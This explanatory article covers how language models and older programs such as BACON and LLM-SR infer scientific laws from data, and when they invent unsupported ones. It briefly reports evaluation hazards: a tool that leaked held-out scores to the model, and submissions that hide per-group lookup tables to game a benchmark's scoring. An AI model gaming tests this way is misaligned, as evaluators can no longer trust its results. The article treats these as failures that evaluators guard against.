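# How language models infer laws from observations, and when they invent them

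## What is a language model asked to do when it is asked to find a law?

A scientific law is a general relation between quantities that covers both measured cases and cases nobody has measured yet. For decades, researchers have written programs that search data for such relations, and in recent years they have used large language models for this, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model has already learned a great deal of science from textbooks and papers, which helps it guess well from little evidence. Because of that learning, it can also state a correct law that it did not find in the observations, or a convincing one when the observations contain no law.

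Four pendulums are enough to show what the task involves. Someone times them in one room and notes:

- A pendulum 0.25 m long with a 50 g bob takes 1.00 s to swing out and back.
- A pendulum 1.00 m long with a 50 g bob takes 2.01 s.
- A pendulum 1.00 m long with a 200 g bob takes 2.01 s.
- A pendulum 2.25 m long with a 200 g bob takes 3.01 s.

A model is given these sentences and asked what determines the period, the time of one full swing. A good answer is that the period is proportional to the square root of the length and doesn't depend on the mass of the bob. In symbols, T = c√L, where T is the period in seconds, L is the length in metres and c is about 2.01.

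That formula is a *law*, which from here on means a structure together with the values of its constants. The *structure* is which quantities enter the law and how they combine, without the values of the constants. Here it is "some number times the square root of length". A *constant* is a number, such as c, that keeps one value across all the observations the law covers. A *variable* is a quantity that takes different values across the observations. Length, mass and period all vary in the list, but only length and period enter the law.

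*Latent variables* are quantities that affect the observations but are not recorded in them. The width of the swing is one. A pendulum released at 20 degrees takes about 0.8 per cent longer than one that barely moves. For a one-metre pendulum the difference is 0.015 s, enough to change the last digit of the reading. The strength of gravity is also latent, but it was the same for all four pendulums, so c includes its effect.

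A statement is *grounded* when the observations and any context supplied with them support it, whether or not it is also known from other sources. "The mass of the bob makes no difference" has some grounding, because two of the pendulums differ only in mass and have the same period. "A one-metre pendulum on the Moon would take about 4.9 s" is true but has no grounding, because it depends on facts about gravity that the four sentences do not contain. Truth and grounding are separate properties, so a grader who checks only one cannot infer the other.

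A task can require the model to show the evidence for its claims in its answer. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a report format in which the model must list, for every claim, the numbered steps that supplied the evidence, the assumptions it checked and those it did not. The model may not add new explanations when writing the report.

A different check uses *held-out data*, observations that the evaluator keeps from the model and uses only to test its law. For example, the evaluator could hold out a fifth pendulum, 4.00 m long. The formula predicts a period of about 4.0 s, and a stopwatch measurement would match.

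### Three kinds of invention

An *invented law* is a stated regularity, variable or term that the supplied observations do not support. It comes in three kinds, and the pendulums can illustrate each.

A model can wrongly infer a regularity from *null data*, observations designed to lack the relation the model is asked about. Suppose an evaluator times the same one-metre pendulum on four successive days, gets 2.01, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 s, and asks a model how the period depends on the day. The differences are no larger than the timing error, so a model that answers "the period lengthens slowly through the week" is reporting a law that the data don't support.

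A model can also find a real relation and then add a variable or term that the data don't support. It might give the square-root law and multiply it by a small correction for the mass of the bob. This error is harder to catch, since the rest of the formula is right and a small extra term hardly changes the predictions.

A model can also impose a remembered law on data that do not show it. If the readings are changed so that the period is proportional to length (0.50 s at 0.25 m, 2.00 s at 1.00 m and 4.50 s at 2.25 m), a model that still answers with a square root is answering from memory. Zhang (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, using descriptions of a world where force is proportional to speed (F = mv). In four of five trials, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to the familiar F = ma, in which force is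 proportional to acceleration.

An invented statement can still be true. Air drag acts on real pendulums, and a light bob comes to rest sooner than a heavy one of the same size. A model that adds this to its answer is right about pendulums, but four periods are not evidence for it. The addition does little harm because a reader can look it up. If the model makes a similar addition about a system nobody has studied, the claim may be wrong but sound just as sure, and the reader will have no source to check it against.

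### Observations in plain words

Researchers pose the task in three main ways, which differ in how much of the sorting into variables and constants they leave to the model.

The simplest request is a plain prompt that gives the observations as text and asks for the rule. In Zhang's F = mv world, the model receives twelve observations in everyday language. One describes a block that moves at its full pace the instant a steady pull begins, and ends with "There is no gradual speeding-up from rest." Zhang instructs the model to propose the smallest self-consistent set of rules that explains every observation, as a numbered list, and to mark any rule that follows from another. A list of banned words, including "acceleration", "mass" and "friction", stops the model from using textbook vocabulary. Two judge models (language models that grade another model's answer) then check the rules against six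 conditions, one of which is that a heavier object moves more slowly under the same push.

Here the model has to do nearly all the sorting, because it gets no list of variables and no blank space where a constant should go. But whoever wrote the observations has already done part of it by choosing what to record. Someone who describes a steady pull or a heavy block has chosen to mention the pull and the heaviness, and to leave out the block's colour and the time of day. Similarly, the pendulum observations record only three quantities out of everything that could have been noted in the room.

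The instruction also implies that rules exist, so a model that found no regularity would have to contradict it to say so. Most of the set-ups that follow also imply this, which matters when a model is given null data.

### Formulas with blanks: symbolic regression and LLM-SR

When the observations are numbers, the task has an older name, *symbolic regression*. This is the automatic search for a formula that fits a table of numbers, whereas ordinary regression fits only the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance, such as a straight line. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces symbolic regression to BACON, a project by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others that rediscovered forms of well-known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. On the pendulum data, such a search would try T/L and get 4.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 1.34, which is not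 constant. It would then try T²/L and get 4.00, 4.04, 4.04 and 4.03, which is constant to within the precision of the readings and gives the square-root law.

Later programs such as PySR, now a standard tool, evolve large populations of formulas by mutation and recombination. Researchers bring in a language model because, unlike these programs, it can use the fact that L is a length.

In the shortest version of the task, the model gets one attempt. The prompt in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) contains a description of each variable and 30 rows of numbers. The model must write every unknown coefficient as a placeholder (c0, c1 and so on, at most ten), because a numerical routine will fit the values afterwards. It must answer "with a formula and nothing else", so it would break the format if it replied that the rows contain no relation.

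The best-known system of this type, *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024), turns the single attempt into a loop. A language model writes the structure of an equation as a short computer program, an optimiser fills in the numbers, and the system feeds the result back to the model. We can follow the loop step by step with the pendulums as the data.

In the task description, the user states which quantity to predict, and names and describes each input. For a problem on the growth of bacteria, the inputs are population density, substrate concentration, temperature and pH. The user also supplies a starting program, normally a weighted sum of the inputs. For the pendulums this would be T = p₀L + p₁m + p₂, where m is the mass of the bob. The user's choice of inputs therefore determines which variables the law can contain. The pendulum law can't include the width of the swing, because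 the data has no column for it.

The model reads the description and, in each round, writes four improved versions of the program as skeletons, with the numbers left blank. At this step it chooses which of the offered variables to use, how to combine them, and where a constant belongs. It can leave out the mass, for example, as in T = p₀√L. Shojaee and colleagues allow at most ten blanks.

An optimiser finds the values for the blanks that best fit the data. It usually uses BFGS, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. These values are constants because the optimiser applies the same set to every row. It cannot change the structure, but at most can effectively remove a term by pushing its coefficient towards zero.

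In the pendulum example, fitting the starting program gives mass a false effect. The best fit is roughly T = 0.945L + 0.0004m + 0.894, with the mass in grams. The mass term adds about 0.06 s more for the heavy bob than for the light one, although the two one-metre pendulums have the same period. This happens because the period does not depend linearly on length, and the mass term compensates for part of the misfit. The program T = p₀√L has no mass term, and fitting it gives p₀ = 2.01.

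The system scores each program by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. The straight-line program scores about −0.015 and the square-root program about −0.000007.

The system stores programs that beat the previous best, and divides them into ten separate populations so that one early success does not take over. For the next round, it draws two stored programs, favouring high scores and short code, and shows them to the model as examples to improve on. Shojaee and colleagues run about 2,500 rounds and keep the best program, so the loop always returns one, even when the data are a table of random numbers.

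In this loop the model never reads the rows of data. Yang and Thomson (2026) point out in *What Should a Large Language Model See?* that systems like this generally get information about the data only through the score. The model therefore chooses what belongs in the law using the variable names, its prior knowledge and a single number per attempt.

Tests with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, supported this division of labour. Shojaee and colleagues measured error on a simulated oscillator, using a normalised scale where 1 is roughly the error of always answering the average. The full system's error was 0.0000002, but it rose to 0.378 when the model had to write the numbers itself. Removing the descriptions of the problem and its variables raised the error far less, to 0.00005. On data outside the range of the training set, removing them raised it from 0.00004 to 0.007. The descriptions give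 the model useful information, but they also encourage it to recall known equations. On well-known textbook equations the system often reached a low error within 20 rounds, so Shojaee and colleagues built altered equations for their main tests.

Even a very low score does not show that an equation has the right structure. The true acceleration of that oscillator, at position x, contained the term −5x·exp(0.5x). The system recovered the other three terms exactly but replaced this one with 5(1 − exp(x)). The two expressions differ by about 4 per cent at x = 1, about 18 per cent at x = 2, near the edge of the data, and about 80 per cent at x = 4, where there were no data.

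The person who sets up the loop helps determine the law it returns. In *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics*, Morales-Alvarado (2025) applied LLM-SR to simulated particle collisions, looking for formulas in one, two and three variables with up to 4, 6 and 10 constants respectively. Each formula used all the constants allowed, so the number of constants reflects the limit, and the three-variable formula is simply the general quadratic. For the one-variable case, Morales-Alvarado also chose a starting program that vanishes at zero momentum, as theory requires. The resulting formula vanishes there too, while PySR, which used only the data, gave a small non-zero value because the data do not reach down to zero. The formula therefore has this property because of the context the physicist supplied, since the data alone do not establish it.

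Held-out data need the same attention, because a loop that runs thousands of times can end up fitting its equations to any test whose score it sees. Shojaee and colleagues used measurements of how aluminium stretches at six temperatures, and kept the readings at 200 °C out of the fitting. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a library of tools for engineering agents, contains a rebuild of LLM-SR tested on data of this kind. Its developers found that their prompt had been showing the model the held-out score while it proposed equations. They changed the tool to hide the held-out readings until the user has frozen an equation, and then reveal the score once.

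### Choosing what to observe

In every task described so far, the observations were fixed before the model began. An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps by running code or choosing experiments. Some agents still work from a given table. In *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026), for example, the model writes its own code to analyse the data and test equations. Other agents can ask for new observations, which changes the task more than writing code does.

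Passive observation means taking the cases as they come. Suppose an observer records the length, bob mass and period of each pendulum in a clock shop, and the longer pendulums also have heavier bobs. Length and mass would increase together, so the observer couldn't separate their effects using the records alone. An intervention can separate them. The experimenter keeps the length the same, swaps the bob for one of a different mass and times the pendulum again.

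Intervention can also reduce the number of queries a model needs. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) reports an experiment in which a DeepSeek model had to work out which factor was causing a change. The model needed 5.3 queries on average when the factors changed at random, but 3.0 when it could propose which factor to switch on or off.

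Choosing one's own tests can also help the learner make better use of the same evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Under one rule, any one of these objects is enough; under a harder rule, all of them must be present. Some participants chose their own tests, while others each watched a partner's tests. Under the harder rule, 69 per cent of the choosers identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers and 12 per cent of people who proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's. Choosers and watchers saw the same evidence, so the choosers' advantage must come from seeing the answer to a question they had just asked.

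It is unclear whether language models share this benefit. Samiei and colleagues write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions, but they report only active trials for models, so there are no passive results for comparison. Models did differ widely in how well they used the freedom to choose. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in one.

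In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), an agent looking for a numerical law can propose or revise a hypothesis in a form that a computer can run, or it can carry out an experiment. In a task about an altered law of gravity, the agent experiments by choosing two masses and a distance, and the outcome is the force.

A sensible agent picks experiments for which its candidate laws predict different results, as in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026). For the pendulums, the straight-line and square-root formulas differ by at most about 0.15 s on the four listed cases. At 4.00 m they differ by about 0.7 s, so that is the pendulum to build next. An agent can also settle too early on its first hypothesis, which *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) links to some failures of agents that could run code.

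*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents the fullest version of the task. One of its simulated systems is a small ecology with two recorded populations and a feed that the agent can adjust. The populations compete only through two unrecorded resources. Each population lives on one resource and depletes the one the other lives on. The agent is told which signals it can read and what it can set, but not how many latent variables there are. Some signals may be pure noise.

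Every experiment uses up part of the agent's budget. The agent can add a pulse to one population and watch the effect spread, or hold a population at a fixed value for a while. Holding a population fixed cuts the feedback that runs through it, so the other population's response shows how the held one acts on it. The agent can also read a latent variable at one moment. A request for one more latent variable than exists returns nothing, so the agent can use some of its budget to count them. It then writes a program that specifies the variables, which of them are latent, and up to sixteen constants. A fitter that is the same for all agents finds the constants' values. The score depends only on how well the program predicts experiments that the agent never saw.

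In this setting the agent chooses which quantities to vary and which to hold fixed, while the fitter still supplies the values of the constants. Ji and colleagues could therefore look for the source of the failures by fitting the true structure to the data the agent had collected. In 268 of 490 failed investigations, that structure passed the tests, so the agent had enough observations but wrote down the wrong form.

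### How the data reach the model

Changing the names or form of the same measurements can change a model's answer. If a column is headed "temperature" rather than "x2", the model can draw on what it already knows about physics. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) hides the names from all the systems it compares, so they have to work mainly from the observations.

The form in which data are presented matters most when there are too many to read. Yang and Thomson studied fields, which are quantities spread over space that change with time, such as the concentration of a chemical across a dish. Each of their 44 simulated fields was a grid of 64 by 64 points over 50 moments. They asked the model QwQ-32B to name the terms of the equation that produced the field. They gave it either ten slices of the raw numbers, about 1,230 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or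 a summary of about 310 tokens with measurements that a physicist would make, which their paper's title calls physical invariants.

The central measurement works much like the constant ratio in the pendulum data. Any such field is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. If it obeys a linear equation with diffusion of strength ν and growth of strength σ, each wave shrinks at its own steady rate r = νk² − σ, where k is larger for shorter waves. The points on a plot of r against k² then lie on a straight line with slope ν and intercept −σ. If they stray from the line, the equation probably contains a nonlinear term. Other measurements show whether the waves oscillate and whether the pattern drifts in one direction.

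Yang and Thomson scored the answers by the overlap between the proposed terms and the true ones, from 0 for none in common to 1 for a perfect match. With the measurements, the model averaged 0.720 and found exactly the right terms for 14 of 44 fields. With the raw slices, it averaged 0.225 and found them for 2 of 43. Part of that gap comes from 15 raw-slice answers that could not be scored. But even if the average counts all 15 as zeros, the remaining answers would average only about 0.35, below the 0.391 scored by guessing the same set of terms for every field.

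In another run, the model received measurements from a different field, and the average fell to 0.244. So the model uses the measurements it is given, and it follows wrong ones as readily as right ones. The evidence is narrow because it covers only one model and noise-free fields built from a library of eight terms, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

The choice of measurements also takes part of the decision away from the model. Whoever chose to plot r against k² had already judged that growth and diffusion were likely candidates. The model scored 1.000 on fields with only linear terms and 0.500 on fields with a nonlinear reaction term, because the measurements could show that some nonlinear term was present but not what form it took.

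## How can observations tell a constant from a variable?

Data of any kind show a quantity's effect only if that quantity varied during recording. Otherwise, the data cannot distinguish it from a constant. Suppose y depends on both x and z, so that y = f(x, z), but z had the value z₀ in every observation. The full formula and the shorter one, f(x, z₀), in which z₀ is just a number, then give the same prediction for every observation, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

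### What the four pendulums settle

The pendulum timings support T ≈ 2.0√L for lengths between 0.25 m and 2.25 m. They also support the claim that varying the mass between 50 g and 200 g has no effect larger than 0.01 s, the stopwatch's resolution. But this claim is based on only two pendulums of equal length. The comparison would miss an effect that appeared at 100 g and vanished by 200 g, though physicists rule that out on other grounds.

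Textbooks write the law as T = 2π√(L/g), where g, the strength of gravity, is about 9.8 m/s² at the Earth's surface. The number 2.01 is 2π/√g, but the timings determine only the value of that whole expression. Replacing 2π with 6 and setting g to 8.9 also gives 2.01, and so does replacing 2π with 2.01 and setting g to 1. A model that answers with the textbook formula has stated a true law, but it inferred only the square root of length from the data and split 2.01 into 2π and gravity from memory.

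The timings also don't show that the law holds elsewhere. On the Moon the constant would be about 4.9. Even on Earth, a one-metre pendulum takes about 2.009 s at the equator and 2.004 s at the poles. That difference is too small to notice with a stopwatch, but a pendulum clock moved from the equator to a pole would gain almost four minutes a day.

The same gap in the data can also allow false variables into a law. Suppose the notes had recorded a room temperature of 20 °C for all four pendulums. The formula T = 0.1005 × temperature × √L would then fit exactly as well as T = 2.01√L, and it would predict that the period doubles at 40 °C. The four rows neither contradict nor support this dependence on temperature, so the formula is an invented law.

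A gas in a sealed container shows how an apparent constant can depend on a quantity that was held fixed. At 10 °C, the pressure P (in kilopascals) times the volume V (in litres) of one mole of gas is about 2,355, however much the gas is compressed. Someone who never heated the gas would report the law PV = k, with k a constant. But the product is about 2,438 at 20 °C and about 2,521 at 30 °C, so k depends on temperature and equals 8.32(t + 273), with t in degrees Celsius. Doubling the amount of gas also doubles k, which gives PV = 8.32N(t + 273) for N moles. Only 8.32 and 273 have stayed constant under the changes made so far, and other changes might show that they vary too.

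### BACON and the search for constancy

The BACON programs automated this sort of analysis. For two columns of numbers, they needed only three rules, described in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988). If two terms rise together, BACON forms their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it forms their product. If a term's values are nearly constant, it proposes that the term always has that value. BACON treats each new ratio or product like another measured column, so it can apply the rules again to their own results.

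Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and trace the search on three made-up planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.500 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

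D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P, which rises. Since D/P falls while D²/P rises, the program then multiplies them to get D³/P². This equals 1 for all three planets, so the search stops.

Real measurements never agree this well, so "nearly constant" needs a definition. In Miller and Banerjee's version, a term is constant if every value lies within a chosen fraction of the mean. The values 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25 have a mean of 1, so they count as constant with a tolerance of 30 per cent and as varying with a tolerance of 15 per cent. If the program finds no relation, it widens its tolerances and tries again. Miller and Banerjee note that it will therefore always find a relation for every data set. Widening the tolerances helps when noise hides a real law, but it also means the program can never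 report that there is no law.

BACON also has no other knowledge to check its table against. Langley and Zytkow illustrate the rules with a falling body, for which distance divided by time squared comes out at about 9.8. A real body falls about 4.9 m in the first second, so if the columns are in metres and seconds, the idealised distances are double the real ones. BACON still returns the law that fits the table, which is grounded in the data but false of the world, unlike the textbook answer about the pendulum, which is true but not grounded in the data.

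People can also find Kepler's law from bare numbers. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 4 of 14 people given the planetary figures, without being told what they were, found the law using search rules similar to BACON's. However, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a critical history of the BACON programme, objects that the program did not use the data available to the original discoverers and that its method does not match theirs. The objection matters here because whoever prepares a table with exactly two columns, both relevant, has already chosen which quantities belong in the law.

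With more than two quantities, BACON changes one at a time and treats the constants it finds at one level as variables at the next. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) gives the example of a gas. The program first holds temperature and amount fixed and finds that PV is constant. It repeats the experiment at other temperatures, collects the different values of that constant, and searches them for a law as it would measurements. Then it does the same for the amount of gas.

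Varying an irrelevant quantity, such as the mass of a pendulum's bob, leaves the result unchanged. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* lists discovering and ignoring irrelevant variables among the program's abilities.

BACON states each law together with the values of the quantities it has not yet varied, and drops a condition only after varying that quantity. For the pendulums, it would give "T = 2.01√L, in this room, at this width of swing". A successor called FAHRENHEIT also looks for the limits within which a law holds. In one example from Langley and Zytkow, it mixes 5 kg of mercury with 0.1 kg of water at 30 °C and finds that the final temperature is a linear function of the mercury's starting temperature. It then changes that starting temperature in doubling steps until the law fails, and locates the boundary by successive halving. The law holds for starting temperatures from −18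 °C to 142 °C. At those limits, the formula gives final temperatures of 0 °C and 100 °C, where water freezes and boils.

### When is an unobserved quantity justified?

So far every term has been a combination of measured columns. Later versions of BACON could also introduce a quantity that nobody had measured. Langley and colleagues give the program three batteries and three wires, identified only by letters, and the current for each pairing:

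| Battery | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z | Ratio to battery A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.476 | 4.876 | 3.059 | 1.000 |
| B | 3.978 | 5.580 | 3.501 | 1.144 |
| C | 5.563 | 7.803 | 4.895 | 1.600 |

BACON can't use a wire's letter label in an equation, so it assigns each wire a number, the current that wire carried with battery A. Langley and colleagues call such a number an *intrinsic property*, and this one is the wire's conductance. BACON hasn't discovered anything yet, because with battery A, current equals conductance by definition.

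In the second row, which uses battery B, all three currents are 1.144 times the stored numbers, which the definition did not guarantee. With battery C, all three are 1.600 times the stored numbers. The program can now give each battery a number too, which corresponds to its voltage.

Three things justify the new quantity. First, the same value for a wire works with every battery. In a similar experiment with mixed liquids, BACON assigned each substance a number that physicists call its specific heat (1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol). The values it found for substances in the second container also worked for substances in the first.

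Conductance also predicts new cases, which it could not do if it only relabelled old measurements. If a fourth battery drives a current of 5.00 through wire X, the battery's ratio is 1.438, and the currents through Y and Z should be 7.01 and 4.40.

Finally, giving each wire and each battery its own number can take fewer numbers than listing every current. Three wires and three batteries need six numbers, one of which is set to 1 by convention, so five numbers replace nine currents. Ten of each would need 19 numbers for 100 currents. With a single battery, this saves nothing, because each wire needs one number to account for one current.

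Some proposed properties do not carry over to new conditions. Friction, for example, depends on both surfaces in contact, so a value assigned to one surface alone will not hold when that surface is paired with a different one. When BACON.5 finds no linear relation between the old values and the new ones, it keeps the values tied to the conditions in which it obtained them.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, make the same case for mass. When two blocks joined by a stretched spring are released, the ratio of their accelerations is the same however far the spring was stretched. Each pair of blocks has its own ratio, so by the paper's count n blocks need n² numbers. If each block has a mass, n numbers are enough. Unlike the separate ratios, the masses also imply that the ratio for blocks X and Z must equal the ratio for X and Y times the ratio for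 Y and Z, which an experiment could prove wrong.

By these standards, four pendulums in one room don't justify introducing gravity. The new quantity would appear once, replace one number with two, and add no predictions. Including falling stones and measurements from the Moon would justify it. For a stone dropped in the same room, the distance fallen divided by the square of the time is about 4.9 m/s², half of g. On the Moon it is about 0.81 m/s². Multiplying the pendulum constant by √g gives about 6.29 in both places, close to 2π. A single quantity, different in each place, therefore accounts for both falling stones and swinging pendulums, which is evidence for writing 2.01 as 2π/√g.

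### Universal constants and group parameters

On this evidence, the pendulum constant is a number of an intermediate kind. Within one place it never changes, and between places it does. A *group parameter* is a number with one value inside each group of observations (one place, one material, one planet) and different values in different groups. A law with both kinds of number has the form

y = f(x; θ, φ_g).

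Here x stands for the variables, θ for the universal constants that all groups share, and φ_g for the parameters of group g. For pendulums, T = φ_g L^θ, where θ is ½ everywhere and φ_g is 2.01 in the first room and 4.9 on the Moon.

Data from a single group cannot show which numbers belong in θ and which in φ. If every row comes from group 1, φ₁ has one value throughout the data, just like θ, so moving a number from one list to the other changes no prediction. Data from a second group can show that a number differs between groups, but not that it is universal, because a number with the same value in two groups may still change in a third.

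In Kepler's law, for example, D³/P² is 1 for every planet of the Sun, with distances in units of the Earth's distance and periods in years. An observer who knew only planets could reasonably call that value universal. But for two of Jupiter's moons, Io and Callisto, it is about 0.00095. The exponents are the same in both systems, while the value of D³/P² is a group parameter, proportional to the mass of the body at the centre.

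Ordinary symbolic regression has no way to represent a number that is constant within each dataset but differs between datasets. LLM-SR, for instance, fits one set of parameter values to all the rows. *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (2024) takes several datasets, refits the parameters of each candidate formula to each dataset separately, and looks for one structure that fits them all. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, de França and colleagues, 2025) used five collections of real data to compare four programs that do this. Two of the programs, PySR and Φ-SO, could also fit constants shared by every dataset, and many of the most effective formulas used such constants.

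One of those collections shows how a group parameter can stand in for a variable. It records the friction of a liquid in six pipes of increasing roughness, with each pipe treated as a group. PySR fitted the data very accurately with one parameter per pipe and three shared constants. But as Russeil and colleagues point out, roughness is continuous and ideally belongs in the equation. The next step, as in BACON, would be to compare the six fitted values with the six roughnesses and search for a law that connects them. Such a law could predict the friction in an untested seventh pipe.

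Language models now face the same decision in a benchmark. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) poses 118 problems from current research, 52 of which have several groups. For these, the model must write one formula and list separately the constants that all groups share and the parameters to refit in each group. Its instructions are to leave the list of shared constants empty "unless a constant is truly universal". The formula may not take the group's label as an input, because it could then use different numbers for different groups. The benchmark also holds out whole groups for scoring.

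If a model declares a group parameter universal, its law will fail on the next material or planet. If it declares a universal constant local, the value is fitted separately to each group, and the law describes less of what the groups have in common. A model can also hide numbers in its code by storing a lookup table or a profile of each group. Huang and colleagues use a judge model to check for this and give a failing submission zero for scientific validity. On the problems with fixed real data, the share of submissions that failed this check ranged from none for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

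Separating the two lists takes enough groups and enough data within each group. When Huang and colleagues built simulated versions of their problems, they left out groups with fewer than eight usable records because these were too small both to fit the group's parameters and to estimate its noise.

### Identifiability

A number in a law is *identifiable* if changing it would change the predicted observations in a way that adjusting the other numbers could not cancel. The pendulum's factor a and gravity g are not identifiable from periods measured in one place, even with many pendulums, because doubling a and quadrupling g leaves a/√g the same.

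Such combinations turn up even in very successful laws. In Kepler's third law, D³/P² equals GM/4π², where M is the mass of the central body and G is the universal constant of gravitation. Orbits determine only the product GM. Astronomers therefore know that product for the Sun far more precisely than they know the Sun's mass in kilograms, which requires a separate laboratory measurement of G. Similarly, in the spring experiment, doubling every block's mass leaves all the ratios unchanged, so somebody has to pick one block as the standard.

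Two variables that always move together cause the same problem. If each bob in the clock shop weighs exactly 100 g per metre of pendulum length, then T = 2.01√L and T = 0.201√m, with m in grams, give identical periods for every clock. So does any formula T = cLᵃmᵇ in which a and b add up to ½ and c is adjusted to match. The sum of the exponents can be found from the records, but a and b can't be found separately. If the two variables move together only approximately, the data are enough to separate the exponents, but doing so may take very precise measurements.

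In other cases a quantity is identifiable in principle but not in practice. The stopwatch could barely detect the effect of a 20-degree swing on the period of a one-metre pendulum. At 5 degrees the effect is about 0.001 s, so detecting it would take many repeated timings or a better instrument.

*Dimensional analysis*, which checks that both sides of an equation have the same units, can sometimes reveal that a constant contains a hidden quantity. The period is in seconds, the length in metres and the mass in kilograms. No combination of metres and kilograms makes seconds, so the number 2.01 must have units of seconds per square root of a metre. This suggests that the list is missing a quantity that involves time. If that quantity is an acceleration g, in metres per second squared, then √(L/g) is the only combination of L, m and g with units of seconds. The law must then be T = C√(L/g), where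 C is a pure number. Mass drops out because nothing else on the list has units containing kilograms.

COPER, a discovery program that Langley and Zytkow describe, uses the dimensions of the measured quantities to limit the terms it considers and to judge whether the set of quantities is complete. If the set is incomplete, the program searches for further quantities that nobody has observed.

The argument is powerful, but it assumes something the timings don't show, that the list is complete once g is on it. For a bob bouncing on a spring, the spring's stiffness also has units that include kilograms, and the period does depend on mass. Dimensional analysis also can't determine the value of C. And a convenient choice of units can make a constant's units easy to overlook. In the table for Kepler's law, the constant is 1, but it has units of distance cubed over time squared.

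### What does an extra constant cost?

Adding a constant to a formula can't make its best fit worse, so a search based only on fit tends to choose formulas that are too long. Russeil and colleagues saw this with a program called Operon, which had no limit on the number of parameters. Given more computation, it achieved the lowest errors overall, but often with far too many parameters. They recommend a score that penalizes each parameter.

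The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, is a common choice. When the size of the measurement error σ is known, it is

BIC = (sum of squared misfits)/σ² + k ln n,

where k is the number of fitted constants, n is the number of observations, and lower is better. *Minimum description length* reaches almost the same charge from another direction. It prefers the formula that gives the shortest complete message: the formula itself, the values of its constants, and then the remaining errors needed to reconstruct the data. Each constant adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits, or one bit for four observations.

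For the four pendulums, with an error of 0.01 s, the comparison is:

| Formula | Constants | Misfit | Charge | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = a√L | 1 | 0.278 | 1.386 | 1.664 |
| T = a√L + bm | 2 | 0.277 | 2.773 | 3.050 |
| T = a + bL + cL² | 3 | 0.000 | 4.159 | 4.159 |
| T = a + bL | 2 | 636.7 | 2.8 | 639.5 |

The straight line fits badly enough to be rejected on that basis alone. Adding the mass term reduces the misfit by 0.001 but adds a penalty of 1.386, which makes the score worse overall. The third formula, a parabola, fits perfectly because the data contain only three different lengths, and a parabola with three constants can pass through any three such points. But it predicts that a 4.00 m pendulum has a period of 2.98 s, slightly shorter than that of the 2.25 m pendulum, while the square root formula predicts about 4.0 s.

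These margins are small. A BIC difference of d corresponds very roughly to odds of e^(d/2), so the odds in favour of leaving out the mass term are only two to one. BIC is an approximation for large samples, and four observations are far too few to take those odds literally. With 400 observations and the same negligible improvement in fit, the odds would be about twenty to one. The penalty helps in choosing between formulas that the observations have not yet ruled out, but timing the 4.00 m pendulum would separate the parabola from the square root much more decisively.

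A group parameter adds more complexity than a shared constant because every group needs its own value. With 26 galaxies, one more group parameter would add 26 numbers, while one more shared constant would add one. In Russeil and colleagues' comparison, the best PySR formula for the brightness of six exploding stars had two parameters per star and seven shared constants, 19 numbers in all. The Φ-SO formula had two parameters per star and one shared constant, 13 numbers in all, and they judged its fit comparably good. They expected experts to discard the longer formula as too hard to interpret.

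### The Titius–Bode rule

Astronomers once had a formula that fitted every known planet, predicted two discoveries, and was still not a law. In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius described a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Elert Bode took it up in 1772. In units of the Earth's distance, it is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3k, with k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …

| Body | Rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|
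| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.22 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.07 |

In 1772 the rule took five choices to fit six distances, which was hardly simpler than listing the distances themselves. Three of the choices were the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and the doubling. The other two are easy to overlook. The rule sets k = 0 for Mercury, although halving the value for Venus would give ½ and a distance of 0.55, and it leaves the place at 2.8 empty.

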